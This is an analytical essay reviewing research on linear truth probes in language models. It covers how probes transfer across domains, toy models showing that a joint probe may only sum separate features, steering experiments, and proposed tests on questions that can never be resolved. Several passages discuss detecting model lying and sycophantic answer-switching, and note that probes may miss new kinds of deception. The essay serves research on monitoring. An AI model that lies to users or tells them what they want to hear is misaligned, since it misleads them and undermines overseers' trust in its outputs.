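Ying and colleagues score their probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of true–false pairs in which the probe gives the true statement the higher value. For example, a probe that gives three true statements 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2 ranks four of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.67. Random values give 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Only the order matters, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a probe's values would work as credences. In the datasets of lies, honest and dishonest answers replace true and false statements.

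| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| The five truth types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | about as high as the best single-domain probe |

Probes trained on any one of the five truth types, which include ethics, worked well on the other four. This counts against the division between ethics and factual description that pluralism about truth suggests. But people generally agree on the ethical examples, so a network could classify them correctly by representing which verdicts people accept.

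The low scores on lying may reflect how the data is labeled rather than a separate truth feature for lies in the network. In the expectation-inverted data, the labels are the opposite of literal truth, so a probe for literal truth should fail on them. A probe trained on these labels should rank ordinary statements backwards, and the score of 0.28 shows that it partly did. The joint probe succeeded on both ordinary and inverted statements, so it can't be measuring literal truth. It may come closer to measuring whether the model is misleading the user.

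Sycophantic answers are a fairer test. The results were much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, so that switching always meant giving a wrong answer. But the model may sometimes have changed its mind instead of lying. The opinion of someone with a doctorate in the subject is evidence, and the model switched less often when it was more confident in its original answer. If it came to accept the expert's answer, a truth feature should be high for that answer too, and a truth probe would have no lie to detect.

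Post-training seems to widen the gap between sycophancy and the truth types. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, before post-training, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. (These probes used different settings from those in the table, so the 0.62 isn't directly comparable with the 0.55 there.) Two Qwen models showed the same drop only when Ying and colleagues constrained the probe's weights more strongly. They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether it causes the behaviour.

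### Angles, instructions and difficulty

Ying and colleagues found that the angle between two probes' directions is a poor guide to whether a model has separate truth features. The directions for most pairs of domains were almost at right angles, even when probes transferred very well between the two domains, as with definitional and empirical truth. Some earlier researchers had taken a large angle as a sign of separate features.

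This can happen because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Consider two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine of the angle between them is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. But suppose the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 0.01. Then the second entry hardly affects either score, and the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.998.

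Ying and colleagues therefore compare probes using a cosine similarity that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. This similarity predicts AUROC on other domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. But it is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, so using it to predict AUROC is close to restating that one probe works where the other does.

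The truth direction can also change with the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues showed models either a bare statement or the same statement after a question about whether it was correct. For simple facts, the two truth directions were nearly at right angles. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements also did much worse when the question was added.

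Asking the question also improved transfer between subjects. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, scored 0.96 on simple statements about cities without the question and 1.0 with it. For sums with two operations, transfer was weak without the question and reached 0.96 with it. Statements about arithmetic and city locations have little in common apart from truth, so these results are good evidence that some truth signal in the network is common to both.

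Yet probes failed within a single subject when the task became harder. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". It scored 0.57 on similar statements with five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The network may not fully solve the harder problems in a single pass, but the score of 0.82 shows that the longer lists leave a signal that the first probe misses. If the network had a single truth feature, or one per subject, we would not expect probes trained on easy tasks to fail on harder ones in the same subject.

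### A sum of separate features

Ying and colleagues conclude from the joint probe's success that domain-general truth directions exist. This is correct if it means only that one list of weights works in every domain they trained on. It doesn't follow that the network has a general truth feature.

The toy network with separate scores for geography and arithmetic shows why, once it has a third score for medicine. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be three directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. True statements in domain i have activation uᵢ and false ones −uᵢ. A joint probe trained on geography and arithmetic gets w = u₁ + u₂:

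| Domain | In training data? | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | yes | 1 | −1 |
| Arithmetic | yes | 1 | −1 |
| Medicine | no | 0 | 0 |

The probe classifies every statement in both training domains correctly but gives every medical statement a probability of 0.5. Adding medicine to the training data would produce u₁ + u₂ + u₃, which would work in all three domains and fail in a fourth. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new statements, but only from the domains they had trained it on.

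Noise in the activations makes the two cases differ a little. A probe that sums separate features also sums the noise along each one, while a probe for a shared feature picks up noise along only one direction. For N domains and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, the first probe has an AUROC of Φ(√2 / (0.2√N)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Domains | Sum of separate features | One shared feature |
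|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The noise level in this example is invented, but the example shows that a joint probe can score nearly perfectly on ten domains by using ten unrelated features. A joint probe that stayed accurate over hundreds of domains would be more informative.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) had already encountered this ambiguity with negation in *The Geometry of Truth*. In LLaMA-13B, the truth direction for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for their negations. One explanation is that the network has two separate features, along (0, 1) for affirmative statements and (1, 0) for negated ones. Another is that it has a truth feature along (1, 1) and a second feature along (−1, 1), which rises with truth in affirmative statements and falls with it in negated ones. Both explanations predict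 the same directions, because the second pair of features adds to (0, 2) for affirmative statements and subtracts to (2, 0) for negated ones. Similarly, replacing Bürger and colleagues' t_G and t_P with two separate features, t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones, would fit the data equally well.

In the online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G was an elementary feature or a combination, which might include, for instance, a feature that matches truth in English and reverses in French. Bürger replied that he couldn't rule out a combination, although t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement and lies told in role-play. Confidently ruling one out would require tests on many more kinds of text. A component that reverses in a new domain would be worse than one that reads zero there, because it could make the probe confidently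 wrong.

Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may also be a sum, and that only its domain-specific parts influence the output. They write that universal directions would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it. In the toy network, though, monitoring works only in the domains that contributed to the sum. Ying and colleagues also warn that a broadly trained probe may miss new types of deception.

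The toy network also fits Ying and colleagues' truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. It has only three separate features, yet u₁ works in one domain, u₁ + u₂ in two, and u₁ + u₂ + u₃ in all three. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what a probe can decode, so specific, partly shared and general directions coexist even in this network. To compete with the other two views, the mixed view must include the stronger claim that the network itself computes a general truth value alongside narrower ones.

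### Domains outside the training data

A joint probe that only adds up separate features should score about 0.5 on any domain outside its training data. By this test, the five truth types of Ying and colleagues can't be completely separate, because a probe trained on one works on the others. The evidence that sycophancy shares features with these types is much weaker. Single-domain probes barely transferred to it, so the joint probe may succeed there by adding one more direction.

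Joint training often helps on new datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that training on three question-answering datasets instead of one raised scores on a fourth by 23 to 42 percentage points across three models. Completely separate features would not produce this gain. But these classifiers used several directions at once, so the result is compatible with several partly shared features.

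HaluEval, a dataset of questions, passages and answers, was an exception. Classifiers trained on a set of common misconceptions had an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, below the 0.5 expected by chance, while training on HaluEval itself gave 0.99. *The Confidence Manifold* leaves HaluEval out of its cross-domain average because its format is so different. The reversal is the most worrying result in the paper for someone who wants to trust a probe in an unfamiliar domain, because the scores on the other datasets wouldn't reveal it.

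Ying and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new tasks, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

### Erasing the truth signal of one domain

To find out what truth types share, Ying and colleagues also erased the linear information that separates true from false statements of one type, then trained new probes on the altered activations. If all types depended on a single direction, the new probes should have performed at chance on every type. If the types were separate, transfer among the remaining types should have continued as before.

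The new probes remained nearly perfect on their own truth type. They transferred well to some other types but failed on others, and the transfers that failed varied with the type Ying and colleagues had erased. This variation is their best evidence that truth types overlap in different combinations.

They then fitted a mathematical model that divides the truth signal among groups of domains. It assigned the most signal to directions shared by three to six domains, for example by ethical, definitional and logical truth. However, the model's penalty on the total amount of signal counts each direction only once, no matter how many domains share it. The model therefore favours sharing, because one shared direction incurs a smaller penalty than several specific ones.

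In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a joint probe and removed its direction from the activations. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also did well across domains. After removing these and the directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in most others. The paper is inconsistent about how many shared directions they removed, with counts ranging from 14 in the main text to 22 in an appendix.

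The five general directions may not represent five general features. Many directions can separate the same two clusters, as Burns argued when a similar procedure found twenty. The five could also be different sums of separate features, if each domain spreads its truth signal over several directions. The leftover specific directions may represent either narrow truth features or clues that happen to accompany truth in one dataset. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their statements, most of which another language model wrote, may contain such clues.

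Both experiments measure what new probes can decode after the removal. They don't show whether running the network without the general direction would make its truth judgments less accurate in every domain.

### Steering recall and steering judgment

Steering tests which directions the network uses, and the general direction did badly. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to an incorrect answer's. The domain-specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio itself rose by about 5% and fell by about 7% respectively, so both effects are small. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the incorrect one more so.

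Ying and colleagues think the choice of questions matters. Most of the specific directions came from factual datasets, while the general direction mixed facts with sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction alone did even more harm. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it.

Marks and Tegmark had more success with a different task. They had LLaMA-13B judge whether statements such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'" were true or false. While the model ran, they added or subtracted a direction fitted to other text. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true with the confidence it normally has in true ones, or the reverse.

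| Direction fitted to | Making false statements seem true | Making true statements seem false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.61 | 0.60 |

A direction fitted to statements about cities changed judgments about Spanish words, which we wouldn't expect if the two subjects had completely separate features. The second row also helps distinguish the two explanations of negation. If affirmative and negated statements had separate features, averaging their directions, (0, 2) and (2, 0), would give (1, 1). This average would move the affirmative feature only half as far as the direction for cities alone, so it should have a smaller effect on these affirmative sentences. The effect was larger, which fits a shared truth feature better. But a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims also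 had a large effect, so part of the change probably has nothing to do with truth.

The two steering experiments needn't conflict, because Marks and Tegmark's model had to judge a statement, while Ying and colleagues' model only had to produce an answer. If other models, like Claude, use unconnected mechanisms for recalling a fact and for judging statements about it, then changing a truth feature should change judgments but have little effect on recall. The −0.07 is therefore weak evidence against an elementary general truth feature, but it does count against the idea that a model uses such a feature whenever it recalls a fact.

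## What each view predicts for questions that can never be resolved

A joint probe can do well in every domain that supplied its training labels and still fail in a new one. If a question can never be resolved, nobody can add the missing labels or find out later that the probe was wrong. Anyone who relies on the probe's reading has to assume that the network represents the answer the same way it represents answers people can check. The three views disagree about when that assumption holds.

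### Four kinds of unresolvable question

The simplest questions that can never be resolved are about lost facts. "It rained in Rome on the day Hadrian was born" is presumably true or false, but no weather record for that day survives. A network can still have evidence about it. Hadrian was born in January, and if it rains in Rome on a quarter of January days, a sensible credence is about 0.25.

An untested counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently, such as "If Franz Ferdinand's driver hadn't taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo, there would have been no world war in 1914". Nobody can rerun 1914 to test this claim, although historians can argue about it from well-documented causes.

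A disputed value, such as "It is wrong to eat meat", divides even people who agree about all the relevant facts.

Finally, some statements have no determinate truth value, and more information wouldn't give them one. "Forty grains of sand make a heap" is an example, because neither the sand nor the meaning of "heap" determines exactly where heaps begin.

Philosophers disagree about these boundaries. Some think many counterfactuals have no determinate truth value, and some think the same of value judgments. But a probe measures what the network represents, so how the network treats a statement matters more here than its correct philosophical classification.

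The table shows the reading each view predicts from a probe trained on resolvable questions in many domains. A score near zero before the sigmoid gives a reading near 0.5. The predictions follow from the arguments for each view, although the views' defenders haven't stated them in this form.

| Kind of question | Single-feature view | Separate-features view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost fact | Graded credence that fits related beliefs, such as 0.25 for rain | Graded only if a feature for a checkable subject, such as weather, covers the statement; otherwise a score near zero | Graded, but a domain-specific feature may distort it |
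| Untested counterfactual | Graded credence that fits beliefs about causes | Score near zero, or a reading that follows historians' consensus | Graded, with a pull towards historians' consensus |
| Disputed value | One credence that stays the same when the speaker changes | Reading that follows the consensus or the speaker | Weak general reading, with stronger features for speakers |
| No determinate truth value | Score near zero for the statement and its negation | Score near zero, or a reading that follows how a speaker uses the words | General score near zero, while speaker features may be confident |

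On the single-feature view, a network uses the same feature for a lost fact as for a fact in an encyclopedia, so any evidence the network has about the lost fact should affect the probe's score. On the separate-features view, the probe may just be the sum of the features for its training domains. A statement that activates none of those features then scores zero, like the medical statements in the toy network whose probe was u₁ + u₂.

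The views differ most clearly on disputed values. If the network has a belief feature for each speaker, the reading for "It is wrong to eat meat" should be high in a vegan's blog and low in a cattle farmer's, but if it has one feature for its own beliefs, the reading should be the same in both. Pluralists about truth would expect a separate feature for values even if the speaker made no difference.

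A score near zero is compatible with all three views, so it is the least informative result. It also matters most for the best-known proposal for identifying a model's own beliefs.

### Burns's 50/50 test

Burns proposed to distinguish a model's belief from a feature for human opinion by testing both on questions that only the model can answer. The feature for human opinion should be near 50/50 because people don't know the answers, while the model's belief should be confident.

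Suppose one candidate feature gives readings of 0.97, 0.04 and 0.91 on three unresolvable questions, and another gives 0.52, 0.47 and 0.55. The first feature's readings are on average about 0.45 from 0.5 and the second's only 0.03, so Burns would take the first as the model's belief. If these are the only two candidates, this test provides the one bit of information needed to choose between them, without anyone having to know the answers.

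The test requires the model to know something that people don't. For most unresolvable questions this isn't plausible, because evidence that is lost to people is also missing from the training text. On such a question, a reading near 0.5 could come from a feature for human opinion, from the belief of a model that doesn't know the answer, or from a probe that has found nothing relevant in the activation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) likewise argues that a reading of 0.5 from any uncalibrated probe may mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't tell true from false.

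Worse, the test can pick the wrong feature. People often have firm opinions about things nobody can know. If most people would say that a world war was inevitable in 1914, a feature for human opinion might give 0.1 to the claim about the wrong turn, while the model's own estimate from the evidence might be 0.5. Burns's test would then pick the human opinion instead of the model's belief, because the opinion is more confident. This could happen regularly with disputed values. Canavan and colleagues found that many label-free methods were at least as confident about political claims as about maths.

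Questions with more than two possible answers can at least distinguish a model that lacks information about the answer from one that lacks the feature being probed for. Suppose somebody alone in a room rolled a die and destroyed it without looking. There are six statements of the form "the die landed on n". If a model has no information about the result but its credences are coherent, its credence in each statement should be 1/6, and the six should add up to 1. A probe that finds nothing relevant and has b = 0 gives each statement 0.5, and these add up to 3. With only two possible answers, as in the question about the number of stars, each statement gets 0.5 in both cases, so the sum is 1 either way.

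An auditor would have to vary the number of options, because a probe with a negative bias term b could give 1/6 to everything by accident. If the results were never recorded, the readings should be 1/2 for one side of a coin, 1/6 for one face of a die and 1/52 for one card drawn from a full pack. Passing this test would show that the probe reads something like a credence, but not whether that credence is the model's or a person's, because a person would give the same odds.

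### Readings for places that don't exist

Real activations, unlike the toy network's, contain a lot of other information that can affect a probe's score, so the score won't necessarily be near 0.5 when a feature is absent.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on sixteen open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used true and false statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They also generated statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled these "neither".

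To let ordinary truth probes abstain, they combined three of them, including one by Bürger and colleagues, with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to turn a score into a set of plausible labels. If the set contained both "true" and "false", or was empty, they counted the statement as "neither". The probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false.

Some of these answers are defensible. Bertrand Russell would have counted the sentence about Staakess as false, since there is no such city. But his view wouldn't justify a probe's confident classification of the sentence as true. A probe used on unresolvable questions may therefore give a confident reading for a statement about which the network has no information.

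Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained a probe with three parts, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two. It uses every token in a sentence and learns which ones carry the signal, whereas most truth probes use only the last token. It identified the three classes better than the ordinary probes, including on subjects outside its training data.

From this they conclude that models have a third signal distinct from truth and falsehood, and that truth and falsehood aren't opposite ends of one axis. As evidence for the second claim, they report that the directions for "true" and "false" have an effective rank of 1.93. A value of 1 would mean that both lie on one axis, and a value of 2 would mean that they are at right angles.

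However, a network with a single truth feature could produce the same result if it also represents whether a statement is about familiar things. Suppose its activations have two entries:

| Statement | Truth entry | Familiarity entry |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 |
| False | −1 | 1 |
| Invented | 0 | 0 |

The probe that separates true statements from the other two groups by the widest margin has w = (1, 1). For false statements, the best probe has w = (−1, 1). These directions are at right angles and have an effective rank of 2, although the network has only one truth feature. Each probe also has to exclude the invented statements, which it can do by using familiarity, so the two directions aren't opposite.

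The "neither" signal may also track how familiar the words are, since every invented statement contains made-up names or words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad present these statements as substitutes for things a model couldn't have learned, and they acknowledge that more natural examples are needed. If the signal only detects strange words, the three-part probe could miss lost facts. It wouldn't flag the question about the weather, for example, because Rome, rain and Hadrian are all familiar.

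They also steered models along the probes' truth directions, which changed the probability of correct answers more than that of random ones. But they didn't steer along the "neither" direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks use that signal.

### Changing the labels on unresolvable statements

Anyone who trains a probe must decide how to handle statements that are neither true nor false, and the probe may succeed on ordinary facts even if that decision is bad. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) varied this choice, using 21 open models and the same three subjects. They also added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

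One study trained a probe with only real truths labelled as true, then retrained it with one group of invented or fictional statements also labelled as true. The share of real truths that the first probe accepted and the second rejected was typically below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions.

The choice of labels still matters for unresolvable questions, even though these shares are low. If the retrained probes learned their new labels, then two probes can agree on more than 90% of the real truths and still disagree on a whole class of other statements. As in the counting objection to Burns's proposal, the labels that people can check don't determine the rest.

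The models' answers changed much more. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the invented or fictional statements into a prompt, then asked the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. The table shows the median share of real truths that a model accepted without these statements but not with them. Each range covers two ways of choosing the statements.

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
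|---|---|---|
| Invented | 51–53% | 49–67% |
| Fictional | 17–27% | 29–34% |

This apparent loss of belief could instead be an effect of truth co-occurrence. After a hundred statements about places that don't exist, a good predictor should predict another one, whatever it represents as true about Surat or India. The difference between the probes and the answers is therefore compatible with a stable truth feature that the model doesn't use when the context suggests the text is nonsense.

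### Does truth spread out when a model doesn't know?

Alternatively, the representation itself may change when a model doesn't know the facts. The independent researcher Vicidomini (2026) argues in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* that a single axis captures most of the truth signal for facts a model knows, but less of it as the share of unknown facts grows. If so, a truth direction chosen on well-known facts would be a poor guide to facts that have been lost.

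Vicidomini starts with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracts the activation of one sentence in each pair from that of the other. The axis is the direction along which these differences are largest overall. The method needs pairs with opposite truth values, but it uses labels that show which sentence is true only to decide which end of the axis means "true". Vicidomini compares the axis with an ordinary linear probe, which is trained with those labels. The scores below are AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba.

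| Statements | Pairs | One axis | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts the model knows | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly. As expected, both methods do worse on this dataset than on the common facts. But the claim about a single axis depends on the gap between the methods, which grows by only 0.011. Vicidomini puts the sampling error of one AUROC at about 0.022 with 250 pairs, and the set of common facts has far fewer.

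The gap grows much more when the statements come from two datasets. Vicidomini attributes this to the variety of the statements rather than to a lack of information in the model. That fits both the mixed view and the separate-features view, since a single axis would have to cover several kinds of statement with different truth directions.

Results from fourteen models, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters, don't make the link with knowledge much clearer. Vicidomini reports that within each family of models, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises. The Llama models fit this pattern, but two other families don't:

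| Model | Facts known | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 36% | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2b, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.007 |
| Granite, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 0.144 |
| Granite, 3 billion parameters | 34% | 0.150 |

The two columns are practically unrelated across all fourteen models, with a correlation of about −0.08. Vicidomini warns that the shares of known facts aren't comparable between families, so this isn't an entirely fair test.

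The gap may not measure what Vicidomini takes it to measure, either. A linear probe also reads only one direction, w. If it beats the axis, then the direction along which the pairs differ most isn't the best one for separating true from false, but truth may still occupy only one direction. The gap also depends on punctuation. When Vicidomini left out the full stop at the end of each sentence, the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016, because the last activation then belonged to the answer word.

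Another part of the study gives better evidence about ignorance. Vicidomini fitted a separate truth axis for each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as a person's mother tongue or a country's continent, and measured the angles between the axes. In OLMo-2-1B, only 13 of the relations had an axis that separated true from false with an AUROC above 0.6. The pattern of angles among these 13 was similar across samples of facts, with an average correlation of 0.905, but the correlation fell to 0.586 when all 33 were included. For relations the model doesn't know, the fitted axes appear to be mostly noise.

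All three views predict this, because a model with no information about which statements are true can't separate the true ones from the false ones along any direction. So the result doesn't show whether the model has a general truth feature that reads "unknown" or no applicable feature. All of Vicidomini's relations also involve stored facts, and a truth signal like that of the one-layer network has nothing to compare when no answer is stored. Vicidomini has registered a prediction about sums, whose truth a model has to compute, but hasn't tested it yet.

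### Coherent readings and forecasts

The single-feature view predicts that readings for lost facts and counterfactuals should be graded and fit related beliefs. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters for this kind of coherence. Their probe gives each statement probabilities of being true, false and neither. They applied it to pairs of statements, P and x, and to the conditional "Given x, P".

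Dies and colleagues use a logic in which the conditional "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false. So the probability that "Given x, P" is true shouldn't exceed the probability that P is true. They calculated how far the readings for each pair were from the nearest set that satisfies this rule and three similar ones. Few sets of readings satisfied all four rules exactly, but the median distance in each subject was only between 0.015 and 0.062.

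A probe's readings can come close to satisfying the rules and still contain little information. For example, a probe that assigned 1/3 to true, false and neither for every statement would satisfy all four rules exactly. Dies and colleagues also trained the probe for conditionals on labels that follow this logic, so some of the coherence may come from the probe's training rather than from the model.

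Their behavioural test is harder to explain this way. They call a belief stable if the model would keep it given most of the other statements it doesn't reject. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more under repeated challenges than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities. So the readings for conditionals carry some information about how the model behaves. But the test covered beliefs about cities, medicines and words, so it doesn't show that readings for lost facts or counterfactuals would be equally coherent.

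Forecasting questions are closer to unresolvable ones, because a model usually can't have stored the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model receives a question and some retrieved articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a stated confidence. The researchers trained probes on its activations during this reasoning to predict whether the answer would prove correct.

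The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, and the same was true of probes on two other models. The researchers also removed articles from the prompt and measured how the forecasts changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the probes' readings and 0.22 with changes in the written reasoning.

So networks can contain graded information about questions that hadn't been settled when the articles appeared. But Sarfati and colleagues' probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, not whether a given statement is true. To do this, they may only need to detect how hard the question is. The forecasts were most accurate when the prompt already contained the correct answer, so a probe could also do well by detecting whether the answer was there. And the researchers trained the probes on known outcomes, which don't exist for questions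 that can never be resolved.

### Why more domains don't settle the matter

The natural way to gain confidence in a truth direction is to test it on more domains. A calculation with three hypotheses shows what this can achieve:

- Unified everywhere: the network has one truth feature, and it also works for unresolvable questions.
- Unified over resolvable questions: the network has one truth feature that works wherever people can check, and nowhere else.
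- Separate: each domain has its own feature.

Suppose the three hypotheses are equally likely at first. An auditor trains a probe on some domains and tests it on another. The probe passes with probability 0.9 if either of the first two hypotheses is true. If the features are separate, it passes with probability 0.3, since it might pass by luck or because two domains are similar. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each hypothesis after a pass is its prior probability times its pass rate, divided by the sum of these products over all three.

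After passes on three held-out domains, the products are proportional to 0.9³ = 0.729 for each of the first two hypotheses and 0.3³ = 0.027 for the third. The probability that the network's truth feature is unified everywhere is therefore 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.729 + 0.027), or about 0.49.

| Domains passed | Unified everywhere | Unified over resolvable questions | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
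| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | less than 0.001 |

The tests are very good at ruling out separate features, but the probability of the first hypothesis can never rise above 0.5, because every domain with labels is resolvable and the first two hypotheses make the same predictions about resolvable domains. Failures wouldn't help to choose between them either, since the probability of a failure is 0.1 under both.

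One might object that the second hypothesis is contrived and deserves a lower starting probability. A network has no information about which questions people will be able to check, so it's unclear why its truth feature would apply only to those questions. If the starting probabilities were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the first hypothesis would end at about 0.66 after three passes.

But the boundary needn't be exact, and the network doesn't have to represent whether a question can be checked. Questions that people can check tend to have answers that many texts repeat, so the network can store those answers and compare statements with them. People also give consistent verdicts on these questions, which makes a truth feature useful for prediction. A feature that depends on either the repeated answers or the consistent verdicts would fade out roughly where people can no longer check. How much weight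 to give this hypothesis depends on arguments about training, which more successful tests on labelled domains can't replace.

Choosing between the first two hypotheses requires a test with a different pass rate under each. Suppose the pass rate is 0.9 for a feature unified everywhere, 0.5 for one unified only over resolvable questions, and 0.3 for separate features. One pass would raise the probability that the feature is unified everywhere from 0.49 to about 0.64, and three passes would raise it to about 0.85. Such tests can use questions whose answers the experimenters hold back, questions that resolve later, or logical links between unresolvable and resolvable claims.

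### Questions whose answers experimenters hold back

In the first kind of test, one group of researchers knows the answers to a set of questions and a second group doesn't. The questions could concern unpublished measurements or documents in a closed archive. The second group chooses a truth feature using labels from other subjects and records the feature's readings on these questions before the first group reveals the answers. This guards against the common mistake of trying several features and keeping the one that does best on the test questions.

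Its weakness is that answers hidden from the auditor may still be available to the network. If they appeared in the training text, the network treats these questions like any other resolvable ones, and the first two hypotheses both predict success. If nothing in the text bears on the answers, the network doesn't know them, and both hypotheses predict readings that can't separate true from false. The useful questions are those whose answers follow from things the network has learned, although no text states them. Such questions are hard to find, and researchers would have to establish independently that the network can work out the answers.

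Experimenters could avoid part of this problem by inventing a world. They could train a network on generated texts in which some facts leave clues, such as footprints or missing money, but no sentence confirms or denies those facts. For the network, the facts would be like lost ones, but the experimenters would know both the truth and the credence that the clues justify. The main doubt is whether such a network would develop the same features as one trained on ordinary text. The same doubt already applies to the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues.

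### Questions that resolve later

Researchers could also record a feature's readings for open questions and score them once the answers are known. Because the answers aren't known beforehand, no one can tune the probe to them, and they can't have leaked into the training text. A feature that tracks human opinion would also lose points whenever people turn out to be wrong.

Separating such a feature from the model's own belief can take many questions, because the two will usually agree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of questions, and the model's belief is right in 60% of those cases. Researchers would need about 190 disagreements, and therefore about 1,900 questions, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The forecasting data that Sarfati and colleagues used has a public test set of 302 questions.

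A more basic problem is that every question in the test eventually resolves. The training text contains thousands of earlier elections, matches and share prices with known results. A network could pass the test by learning one truth feature for the kinds of questions that tend to get resolved. The test would be most informative for events unlike any that have been settled before, but those are rare and often take decades to resolve.

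### Entailments from unresolvable to resolvable claims

The third approach uses unresolvable questions directly. If an unresolvable claim U entails a resolvable claim R, then U can't be more probable than R:

P(U) ≤ P(R)

We can't check whether Julius Caesar ate an apple on the morning of his death. But we know he was in Rome, which rules out the claim that he ate an apple in Athens that morning. A belief feature that extends to such questions should therefore give that claim a value near zero. A probe that detected nothing relevant and gave it 0.5 would fail this test.

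The test excludes almost nothing when R is true. "Caesar ate an apple in Rome that morning" entails that he was in Rome, so the credence in it can't exceed a number close to 1. Even when R is false, the result may depend only on the resolvable part of the sentence. A probe could detect that "Caesar" and "Athens" don't fit together without detecting anything about the apple, so a feature that works only for resolvable claims could also pass.

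Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing claims with the same resolvable part. "Caesar ate an apple in Rome that morning" can't be more probable than "Caesar ate a piece of fruit in Rome that morning", and neither claim can be checked. If the probe's readings follow many such orderings, they depend on the unresolvable part too. But the test then no longer connects the readings to anything people can verify. A probe reading a feature that represents a well-informed person's guesses would also get the orderings right.

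Entailments are also more useful for testing some kinds of question than others. Many counterfactuals contain assumptions about what actually happened, which researchers can vary just as they can vary Caesar's location. "It was wrong of Brutus to kill Caesar" entails that Brutus killed Caesar. But a general value claim such as "cruelty is wrong" entails almost nothing that anyone can check. Experimenters don't know the answer either, and no future event will reveal it. The best available test is to change the speaker and see whether the reading stays the same, as the single-feature view predicts. A feature that tracks a consensus that doesn't depend on the speaker would also pass this test.
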